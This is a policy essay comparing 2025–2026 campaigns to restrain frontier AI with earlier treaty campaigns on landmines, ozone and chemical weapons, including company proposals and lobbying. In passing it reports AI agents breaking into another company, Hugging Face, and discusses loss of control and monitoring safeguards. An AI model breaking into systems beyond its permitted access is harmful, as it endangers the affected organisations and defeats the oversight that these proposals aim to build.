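The largest of these efforts is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched on 22 October 2025. Its single sentence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The press release on the institute's website is now dated March 2026, but Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) confirms the October launch.

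Almost 65,000 people signed within the month, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. They included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The count on the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* page also includes about 5,000 signatures from Ekō's petition.

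The signatories' reasons vary widely. In the press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) quotes the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, who considers superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, worries about human rights and dignity. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objects to AI that imitates people, grooms children and sells advertising.

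The signatories do not agree on what the statement asks for. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says it is not a ban or a moratorium "in the usual sense" and would simply require adequate safety measures. Many other signatories would call it a ban. The statement also leaves open who should impose the prohibition, whether by treaty or national law, and who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

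The Pro-Human AI Declaration is far more detailed, with 33 principles. Its organisers finished it in New Orleans between 26 and 28 January 2026 and published it on 4 March. One principle repeats the conditional prohibition on superintelligence. Others would deny AI systems legal personhood, require bots to be labelled as such, and make executives criminally liable for certain serious harms, according to Hardin (2026), *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*.

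Nguyen (2026) reported in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that about 90 people attended the New Orleans meeting. They did not know who else was coming until they walked in. Company leaders had endorsed the principles the institute drew up at Asilomar in 2017, but this time it deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, explained that corporate interests had always ended up dominating earlier events. Every item won approval from at least 94 per cent of those present. Because the organisers chose the guests, the figure shows that left and right can agree, but not how common such agreement would be elsewhere.

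The signatories range from the Progressive Democrats of America to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Labour support includes the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute. The institute at first announced that the AFL-CIO itself, the main American trade union federation, had signed, but later corrected this. Randi Weingarten, who leads the teachers' union, gave Nguyen a practical reason for the union to join. It might have made some progress on child safety alone, but lawmakers would be more nervous if other unions, churches and some of its political opponents asked for the same thing.

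Religious bodies add an audience that technical experts seldom reach. The Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association signed the declaration, and the papal adviser Paolo Benanti signed the Statement on Superintelligence. Pope Leo XIV has also addressed AI in an encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, a formal letter on Catholic teaching that carries more authority within the Church than a speech or a signature on a petition. Most of the world's 1.4 billion Catholics live in Latin America, Africa and Asia, where the groups campaigning on frontier AI have little presence. The Holy See, which governs the Church, can also join treaties, and it ratified the 2017 treaty on nuclear weapons the day the treaty opened for signature.

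The third text came from the human rights network. On 29 September 2026 a group of organisations called for an immediate global moratorium on frontier AI. Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* counts both organisations and individual experts in the often-quoted figure of more than 60. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reproduces the text. The signatories ask governments to halt the development, financing and sale of frontier models and to start negotiating a binding international agreement. They also want companies to stop deploying these models and investors to stop funding them.

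The moratorium would last until five conditions were met. Independent assessors would certify models before release. Companies would disclose their safety spending, failed tests and serious incidents. They would also have to prevent human rights and environmental harm throughout their supply chains, with civil and criminal liability for executives. Governments would prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including runaway self-improvement, and would strictly limit AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

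This is a clear case of a coalition adding to its demand. The signatories work on labour, gender, race, education and the environment, among other subjects, and the conditions reflect that range. A government worried only about losing control of AI would have to settle several other arguments before it could lift the moratorium. The text also defines frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models with the potential for severe or widespread harm. Read literally, that definition would take products people already use off the market.

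| Coalition | Who signed or joined | Shared demand | Does it ask for a treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBL | Over 1,200 organisations by 1999 | Total ban on anti-personnel mines | Yes |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Almost 65,000 individuals in the first month | No superintelligence until two conditions are met | Leaves the means open |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration | About 40 organisations and more than 100 individuals | 33 principles, including the same conditional prohibition | Its announcement mentions none |
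| September 2026 moratorium call | More than 60 organisations and experts | No frontier AI until five conditions are met | Yes |

Organisations that joined the ICBL took on some of its work, whereas signing a statement on AI commits nobody to anything further. Most of the visible activity comes from the organisers. The Future of Life Institute had already launched an advertising campaign in five American states, with a budget of up to $8 million, when it published the declaration. Its tax status bars it from endorsing candidates, and Nguyen found it unclear how the movement would turn its principles into results at elections. Some signatories, including ControlAI and PauseAI, do lobby or protest regularly, but they did so before they signed.

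### Extinction risk and present harms

For years, people who worried about AI were divided into two camps. One feared that future systems could escape human control and kill everyone. The other studied present harms and regarded talk of extinction as a distraction. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) traces the division partly to different standards of evidence. Some people will act on a risk they can't yet measure, while others want to see the harm first. The two camps also disagreed about whether rules written now would still make sense for much more advanced systems.

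The argument sharpened in 2023. In May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had joined leading scientists in signing a one-sentence warning about extinction. To a sceptic, it looked odd that companies would warn about their own products and keep building them. When the UK held a summit on AI safety that November, Amnesty International (2023) urged the government not to be led by "speculative discourses on 'existential threats'" and to listen to the workers and communities that AI was already affecting.

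By September 2026 this division had narrowed. Türk, the UN human rights chief, warned states and companies of growing "existential risks" and asked them to govern frontier AI on the basis of human rights law, according to The Straits Times' *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI*. The moratorium call cites the threat to humanity alongside fraud, surveillance and the loss of entry-level jobs. The day after the call came out, the Business and Human Rights Centre published an opinion piece titled *A global moratorium is the only path to avoid AI apocalypse*. It helped that, as the call's signatories point out, developers at some of the largest AI companies now accept the need to slow down, which makes it harder to dismiss the danger as speculation.

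There is still a dispute about the remedy. On 21 September, heads of state and government called for human control of AI and asked UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards and enable verification, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, welcomed the intention but thought it had the wrong target. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, told reporters that politicians were losing control of the companies, not of a technology, the Swiss financial site cash.ch reported. A worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, and the companies could carry on in the meantime. Yet the EU and the American government could act at once by enforcing European law and existing laws against computer attacks, and by holding developers liable. Spielkamp said the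 irresponsible conduct would soon stop if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

Spielkamp is right about how long a treaty takes. The Council of Europe put AI on its agenda in 2019, and its convention is still not in force. The signatories of the moratorium call, published eight days after the leaders' text, want governments to stop frontier development now and negotiate during the halt. They also want criminal liability for executives. The halt would get around the delay in reaching a treaty only if governments imposed it, and by early December neither the United States nor China had done so.

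Another reply is that existing laws do not reach far enough. European law applies mainly to companies that do business in Europe, and laws against hacking usually apply after someone has broken into a system. Neither would stop a developer elsewhere from training a dangerous model, which is the main reason campaigners want an international agreement. AlgorithmWatch could answer that a treaty without the United States and China would have the same gap, and neither country's leader was among the first to sign the September call. The disagreement is therefore about whether, in the next few years, the two governments are more likely to agree on limits or to join the EU in making full use of the laws they already have.

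Campaigners may not need to choose between a treaty and other measures. Williams says the ICBL pressed for national, regional and international measures all at once. Congress suspended American exports of anti-personnel mines in 1992 and Belgium banned the weapon in 1995, both before the treaty. Those laws gave other governments something to copy. Combining approaches is difficult for a small organisation, because lobbying for a treaty and suing companies require different staff and draw on the same budget.

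### One policy, different reasons

Stix and Maas proposed that the two AI camps work together through what constitutional lawyers call an incompletely theorised agreement. In such an agreement, people who disagree about principles support the same policy, each for their own reasons, and leave the deeper question unsettled. This makes sense when their disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a practical decision can't wait. The standard example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which believers and atheists, liberals and socialists could all accept because it did not require them to agree on where rights come from.

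The ICBL worked in much the same way. A lawyer and a development worker could support the same ban for different reasons, the lawyer because mines harm soldiers and children alike, and the development worker because nobody can farm a minefield. Stix and Maas also cite the scientists who opposed ballistic missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s. These scientists kept to a common policy position and built links with officials and Soviet colleagues, which helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such defences. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, split in a bitter public debate in 2003 and may have lost a chance to influence policy.

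Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements have weaknesses. An agreement can break when circumstances change, because its members never worked out how far it went. It can also cut short a debate that might have led everyone to a better policy. The worst outcome is an agreement on principles so broad that no action follows from them. "Humanity must remain in control", the most popular line in the Pro-Human AI Declaration, comes close to this, since nearly anyone could sign it, including the companies. The prohibition on superintelligence is more specific, but its two conditions put off the question of who decides.

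A left-right alliance can break up quickly, as happened with the American group Humans First. The group grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, and in March 2026 it brought Trump supporters and progressive activists together in a New York church hall. A month later it relaunched as a conservative organisation with an "America First" AI policy under Amy Kremer, who had helped to organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. Kremer told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that the joint effort was a great idea in theory, but that left and right used different language and worked in different ways. Some of Trump's allies suspected instead that wealthy donors had set the group up to persuade conservatives to support regulation, because the original project had received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed by the Facebook co-founder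 Dustin Moskovitz. Kremer denied taking any money from him.

The shared demand continued after the joint organisation ended. In May more than 60 Trump supporters signed a Humans First letter asking him to have the most powerful models examined and approved before release, which many progressives also want. This suggests that a coalition of separate groups with a common demand, like the ICBL, may last longer than a single merged organisation.

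A treaty would be the AI coalitions' hardest test so far. Their members agree that somebody should restrain the companies, and they have aimed most of their work at American politicians. International inspections or a new UN agency would raise the question of who should do the restraining, which the coalitions' statements avoid. Robinson, who also served as the UN's human rights commissioner, would probably welcome both. Signatories who put America first might prefer Washington to act alone.

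### Who is missing

The *Pro-Human AI Declaration* lists about 40 supporting organisations, most of them American. Chinese support for the international appeals has come mainly from scientists and research institutes. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, signed the Statement on Superintelligence, and the Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance backed the 2025 call for red lines, according to The Hans India's *World Leaders and AI Pioneers Urge UN*. These supporters may have influence with officials. But independent groups have little freedom to lobby or protest in China, so a coalition cannot pressure Beijing as it can Washington or London. The ICBL could not either, and it got its treaty without China, but China's absence would be a much greater loss for a treaty on frontier AI.

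Organisations from Africa, Asia and Latin America are easier to find in the campaigns on rights than in those on superintelligence. Media Rights Agenda, which signed the moratorium call, is Nigerian, and the coalition on children's safety has members on every continent. The ICBL also began in rich countries, but when it expanded, people in Cambodia or Mozambique already knew that mines were their problem. Campaigners on superintelligence would have to explain to a government with no frontier AI company why its diplomats should spend time on the subject. Starting with fraud, surveillance and lost jobs may work better than starting with extinction, so the groups focused on extinction have a practical reason to keep groups that work on those issues in the coalition.

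## The part played by scientists and companies

The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals has more members than any other treaty compared here, though it had no coalition like the ICBL behind it. Chemists identified the harm, a few environmental lawyers pressed the American government to act on it, and the largest manufacturer eventually asked for a worldwide limit. Experts and companies can therefore do some of the work of a mass campaign. Both groups have already begun to speak up about AI.

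### The ozone layer

Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants in the 1930s because they were not flammable or poisonous. By the early 1970s CFCs were also in spray cans, foams and solvents. In June 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, argued in the journal *Nature* that the chemicals' stability was a danger. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, releases it, and then reacts with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules this way. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and damages crops.

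Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, called the theory that they damaged the ozone layer unproven. But in newspaper advertisements in 1975, it promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs were a hazard to health.

American consumers began buying fewer aerosols before the evidence was in, as spray cans were easier to give up than refrigerators. In late 1974 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that works largely through the courts, petitioned for a federal ban on CFC aerosols. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would remove CFCs from its sprays, and Oregon passed its own ban. Federal agencies prohibited nearly all CFC aerosols in 1978, and the industry switched to other propellants, some of them cheaper.

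Then progress stalled. As chemists refined their models, the US National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of eventual ozone loss from about 16 per cent in 1979 to between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984. The Reagan administration shelved plans for further limits. European governments, whose producers still supplied the aerosol trade, would accept little more than a cap on production capacity. The framework convention adopted in Vienna in March 1985 required states to cooperate on research but not to make any cuts.

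Two months later Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40 per cent in a decade. No model had predicted the fall, but NASA's satellite records confirmed it. The diplomats who began negotiating cuts in December 1986 all knew about the Antarctic hole, but they largely left it out of their formal reasoning because the finding did not prove that CFCs were responsible. They relied instead on forecasts of global loss.

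Twenty-four states and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Industrial countries agreed to halve their use of five CFCs by 1999, compared with 1986, and to freeze their use of three related chemicals found in fire extinguishers. Developing countries got ten extra years. Two weeks later, scientists who had flown research aircraft through the ozone hole announced measurements linking it to chlorine. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out CFCs completely. They can also tighten limits on chemicals already in the treaty by a two-thirds vote, without another round of ratification. This procedure would be a useful model for an AI treaty whose thresholds need frequent revision.

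### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont backed a global limit on CFC emissions about eighteen months before it agreed to stop making CFCs. In September 1986 a lobby of about 500 American producers and users of CFCs accepted a worldwide limit on the growth of production capacity. Days later DuPont told its customers that it favoured a global limit on emissions, and that substitutes could be ready in about five years if the market justified the investment. It did not support deep cuts. On 4 March 1988, after the treaty had been signed, its chief executive wrote to three senators that the scientific evidence did not show a need for dramatic reductions. Eleven days later a panel led by NASA reported that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

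Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, writes in *Ozone Diplomacy* that some European officials suspected DuPont of hiding substitutes and wanting a treaty to create a market for them. *There's Money in the Air* (1997), by James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, gives a more careful version. CFCs had become a cheap commodity that brought in about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, while the replacements would sell for several times the price and few rivals could make them. But DuPont had cut back its research on substitutes around 1980 and had none ready to sell in 1986. It had reason to expect a profit from a ban, but that does not mean it had planned one.

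The prospect of American rules fits the timing of the 1986 step better. The NRDC had sued the Environmental Protection Agency in 1984 for failing to follow up the aerosol ban, and the settlement set a timetable for the agency to decide on new controls. American producers also remembered 1978, when they lost most of their aerosol business while European producers kept theirs. If the United States was going to regulate anyway, a treaty would at least put foreign competitors under the same limits.

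A third explanation is trade. Parties to the protocol may not import CFCs from states outside it, and the ban later extended to products that contain them. Negotiators had not yet written these rules when DuPont first acted, so the rules cannot explain that step. But they protected producers from being undercut by factories in non-member countries, and they gave other governments a strong reason to join. DuPont's 1988 step followed the new science so closely that the evidence and the company's 1975 promise must have had some influence on it.

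### The chemical industry and chemical weapons

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits states from developing, making, stockpiling or using chemical weapons. Many of the ingredients for these weapons also go into plastics, dyes and pesticides, so inspectors need access to ordinary factories. The chemical industry's main trade associations in the United States, Europe and Japan supported the convention despite these inspections.

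Iraq used poison gas against Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s, made partly with materials from Western companies. The scandal cast suspicion on every exporter and led governments to tighten export controls. At a conference in Canberra in 1989, industry representatives told governments that they would help achieve a ban. Companies then hosted trial inspections and advised on which chemicals to list and how to protect trade secrets. In return, they got inspection rules that were workable for their plants.

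When the US Senate considered the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, the Chemical Manufacturers Association lobbied for ratification. Member countries would soon restrict trade in certain chemicals with non-members, and the association warned that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26.

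Neither industry stood to lose its business. DuPont could sell replacements to the same customers, and commercial chemical companies sold hardly any weapons. Both industries expected restrictions with or without a treaty, and both saw a common rule as protection against foreign competitors or lost trade. They also changed position late, after new evidence or a scandal had made resistance harder to sustain. Where an industry does stand to lose its business, strong scientific evidence may have much less effect. Oil companies resisted limits on fossil fuels for decades, although the evidence on climate change was at least as solid as the evidence on ozone had been in 1987.

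### How united AI scientists are

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, drew on earlier research to examine when experts persuade governments. They do better when an issue is new and uncertain, when they know the decision-makers and have respected data, and when they get involved early. They also need to be more united than their opponents. Belfield thought AI researchers had most of these advantages in 2020, but it was unclear whether they would stay united.

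Scientists also had power over their employers, because companies found them hard to replace. In April 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, and by June the company had announced that it would not renew the contract.

Employees of the leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 28 July. The signatories think companies may be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so the signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The statement had 1,376 signatures by early August, according to Berliner Zeitung (2026).

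The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that signatories want the ability to slow down but do not call for a pause. Their views otherwise differ. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools for this should take and hopes they will not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because having a plan is better than panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wants companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

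The signatories are a small share of the workforce. Andrew Trask compared the first day's names with staff numbers on LinkedIn and found that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's (reproduced in thezvi (2026), *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). But they include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Having such senior signatories gives the statement weight in Washington and also makes it easier for the companies to accept. Unlike the Google employees of 2018, who made a demand of their own management, the signatories of 2026 ask nothing of the companies. Both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the statement, according to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Meta declined to comment.

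Molina and Rowland did not work for DuPont. In AI, the closest thing to an official source of independent advice is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created the 40-expert panel in 2025 to assess evidence without prescribing policy. On 21 September, after the summer's security incidents, the panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", as Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute noted in the statement on that week's UN meetings. The warning reached every government, including the many that have no AI company to advise them.

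In October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. The body would also keep a registry of serious incidents and eventually publish it. According to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, by the Malaysian outlet Lowyat.NET, the signatories consider voluntary commitments insufficient and want developers to keep such models cut off from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. This demand is narrower than a ban on superintelligence, because a developer could meet it and go on building more capable models.

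Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and do not show that AI threatens humanity's existence. The letter's signatories partly agree, calling some of the breaches "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" that stronger test environments would have prevented. LeCun's argument is therefore stronger against limits on capability than against containment standards. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, raised a different objection days before the letter came out, saying that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems.

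The ozone scientists also disagreed, and their forecasts swung widely for a decade. But by 1985, a ground station and a satellite could each measure ozone levels independently. AI scientists have test scores and incident reports, but no agreed measure of how close a system is to escaping control. A government can accept that a breach happened and still believe, as LeCun does, that better engineering will prevent the next one.

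### What the companies have proposed

Company leaders have gone further this year than DuPont did in 1986, at least in words. Berliner Zeitung reports that at the G7 summit in Évian in June, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind supported an American-led international coalition to set binding rules, and said they would slow their own development under those conditions. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, and Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

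Eleven days later Amodei, Altman and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council. Hugging Face was one of the companies that OpenAI's agents had broken into. The three men asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. The day before, Donald Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

The agreement they reached with Trump was much weaker. On 29 September he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four layers of control that developers should set up:

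- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The signatories also accepted that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

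On 30 November, OpenAI and Anthropic each published their own proposals. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Before building more powerful systems, developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards, starting with the ability to reliably monitor what a model does. Altman and Brockman suggest using perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, along with other tests, to decide when a threshold has been reached, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

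This is an attempt to supply the common measure that AI lacks. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but two companies could compare their figures only if they used the same text and corrected for differences in how their models divide it up. A low figure is also a poor guide to whether a particular model can break into a computer, so much of the measurement would depend on the "other tests".

Anthropic proposes American legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because in his view authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first and the benefits are great. The proposed law would require risk assessments before companies train powerful models or use them internally, and testing by public agencies or licensed third parties. Independent evaluators would work inside companies with the same access as employees.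 Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor. If capabilities passed certain limits without matching safeguards, the government could block training or release. Companies would remain liable for harm even if they had followed all the rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

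Supporters of a ban were not satisfied. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman sponsoring a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligence, replied that blog posts are nice but laws are better, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Anthropic had seemed more open to stopping in June, when it raised the possibility of a globally coordinated slowdown or temporary pause, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reports. The two positions are compatible if Amodei objects only to one country pausing alone, but the November essay does not limit his objection in that way.

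### Lobbying and election spending

While company leaders were asking for rules, people in the industry were paying to prevent or weaken them. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety measures for the largest models, and the governor vetoed it. OpenAI dropped its opposition to California's newer safety bills only in September 2026, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*.

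The largest sums go into elections. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, is a super PAC, an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It wants light national rules in place of differing state laws. Its first backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Brockman, who gave in a personal capacity. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored New York's AI safety law.

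| Who | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $125 million raised in 2025 | Electing candidates who favour light national rules |
| Meta | $65 million planned for 2026 | Its own super PACs, mainly for state elections |
| Meta | About $26 million in 2025 | Federal lobbying on all subjects |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | About $3 million each in 2025 | Federal lobbying |
| Anthropic | $20 million in February 2026 | Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards |

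The federal lobbying figures include spending on other issues, such as tax and copyright, so they overstate what the companies spent on safety rules. Anthropic's donation shows that the industry's money goes to both sides. Even so, the Future of Life Institute's advertising budget of up to $8 million looks small beside Leading the Future's. Most of these commitments date from before the summer's incidents, so they are weaker evidence of what the donors want now.

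### Concern or advantage

If company leaders mean what they say, they face the prisoner's dilemma that campaigners also describe, in which whoever slows down alone loses. A treaty or law would solve this the way the Montreal Protocol protected DuPont from European competitors. Critics of the company leaders think they are asking for rules that only they can afford to follow. Berkowitz reports that in September David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their calls would be "just another bid for regulatory capture".

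Both companies have since delayed some of their own work, which could help their rivals. OpenAI says it paused development of its strongest models in September to improve their safety and security, and it cites the ground it lost to rivals as a reason for common standards. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January and plans to try a 14-day wait before new models help with research on their successors. That wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require. This could be because Anthropic worries about being overtaken, or because it wants credit for restraint without giving up much. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Anthropic's shares rose about 9 per cent on the day of the announcement, so investors did not seem to expect much damage.

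The companies' influence over the details gives more support to the critics. AI Central argues that each signatory already operated the controls in the White House accord, so turning them into law would cost the signatories little and their smaller rivals a lot. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has described the safety campaign as a way to keep out competitors. A draft bill by Anthropic that leaked in October would have let the government act against advanced models only if the risk was imminent and catastrophic, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised to revise the bill after safety advocates said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

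The November proposal is harder to explain as an attempt by leading companies to keep out competitors. A power to block training would affect the companies with the most capable models first, and they would get no protection from liability in exchange. The companies also do not agree on a common interest. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic did not sign a July industry letter defending open models, which anyone can download and adapt, though the company denies ever having advocated a ban on them.

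Both readings may be partly right, as they probably were for DuPont. Campaigners have a more practical reason to ask whether the conditions that won over earlier industries exist for AI. The companies expect regulation and want their competitors to face it too. But the best-known AI developers have no equivalent of DuPont's substitutes for CFCs. CFCs brought in about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic earn nearly all of theirs from the models that a strict treaty would limit. Those two companies could accept a slower pace more easily than a ban, and they propose a slower pace. Google and Meta, which earn most of their money from advertising, could better afford a ban, yet neither has asked for one.

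China is the other difficulty. Amodei wrote in September that democracies can slow down only as much as American companies' lead allows, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. An agreement that bound both countries would remove this risk, and Amodei favours coordination with China on safety. But he also wants to block exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China and end its remote access to data centres. A country could escape the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions by joining the treaty. Amodei's restrictions are meant to preserve the American lead, so China could not expect them to be lifted if it accepted the same safety rules. They would therefore give it little reason to sign.

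## How campaigns recruit governments and legislators

Companies and scientists can ask for a treaty, but only a government can propose one to other governments. A government can circulate a draft, tell its ambassadors to seek support, and pay for and chair a conference. Its ministers can also reassure a hesitant ally in private, which a campaigner has no authority to do.

Promoting a treaty takes money and staff, and it may annoy a powerful ally. Most governments that sympathise with a cause will vote for it and do little else. A campaign needs a handful that will work on it for a year or more. The most likely candidates are middle-sized countries with capable foreign ministries and little use for the technology.

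The ICBL found partners at the CCW talks of 1995 and 1996, which left most mines legal, by publicly listing the governments that had declared support for a total ban. The list had about 40 names by May 1996. A government that had spoken warmly about mine victims would find it awkward to be missing from the list. Campaigners also invited diplomats from the listed countries to separate meetings, where some began to plan together.

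### The Ottawa Process

Canada offered to host the next meeting, in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October 1996. Governments could choose to take part in full, by endorsing a declaration in favour of a ban, or to attend as observers. Fifty took part in full and another 24 observed. In his closing speech the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every government to come back and sign a treaty by the end of 1997.

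Axworthy had told the ICBL and the Red Cross about the invitation beforehand, but hardly any of the diplomats in the room. Some diplomats were angry because Canada was bypassing the usual disarmament bodies and had given them 14 months to negotiate. But the invitation worked as a negotiating mandate because it set an aim and a date. States that disliked either could stay away, but they could not stop the others.

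A core group, the few governments that lead a treaty effort with campaigners, then divided up the work. Besides Canada, it included Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, Norway, South Africa and Switzerland. Austria wrote the first draft, and 111 governments discussed it in Vienna in February 1997. That June, 97 governments signed a declaration in Brussels committing them to finish the treaty in Oslo in September. Between these meetings, governments and campaigners recruited other governments region by region. South Africa announced a national ban in February, just before the ICBL held a conference in neighbouring Mozambique, and Mozambique announced its own during the conference.

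The ICBL had a seat in Oslo and could speak but not vote. Canada and some other governments also put campaigners on their delegations. The campaign therefore knew which governments were wavering early enough to respond, and its members in those countries could call a minister or a newspaper the same day. NGOs had no such access to the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention.

The United States joined the talks only in August 1997. It asked for an exception for its mines in Korea, permission to keep anti-personnel mines that it packaged with anti-tank mines, a delay of up to nine years, and a right to withdraw during a war. Some governments were tempted to agree because they wanted the largest military power in the treaty. The ICBL campaigned against any exceptions, and the core group stayed united. The Oslo rules also allowed the text to be adopted by a two-thirds vote, so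 the United States could not block a text that most others wanted. It withdrew its proposals on 17 September, and the conference adopted the treaty the next day. The treaty was signed by 122 states in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December.

### How a norm spreads among states

The American political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink used the landmine ban as an example in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), which became the standard account of how norms spread. A norm is a shared standard of proper behaviour. In their account, campaigners called norm entrepreneurs first persuade governments one at a time, often against resistance. Once enough governments have accepted the norm, a cascade begins, in which others follow because they want to be seen as respectable members of international society, even if nobody at home is pressing them. Eventually people take the norm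 for granted and stop arguing about it.

The cascade starts at the tipping point, which Finnemore and Sikkink thought rarely came before about a third of the world's states had adopted the norm. About 60 states, close to a third, supported a landmine ban in May 1997, and twice as many signed the treaty that December. Finnemore and Sikkink saw a similar pattern in women's suffrage. Until about 1930, countries gave women the vote mainly where a strong national movement demanded it, but many countries did so later with much less pressure at home.

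The figure of a third comes from a few norms that did spread, so campaigners can't use it to predict whether a new one will. Nobody can be sure where a tipping point is until after it has passed. In the spring of 1997, elections in Britain and France also brought in governments that favoured a ban, and both countries might have signed even if the count had stood at 40.

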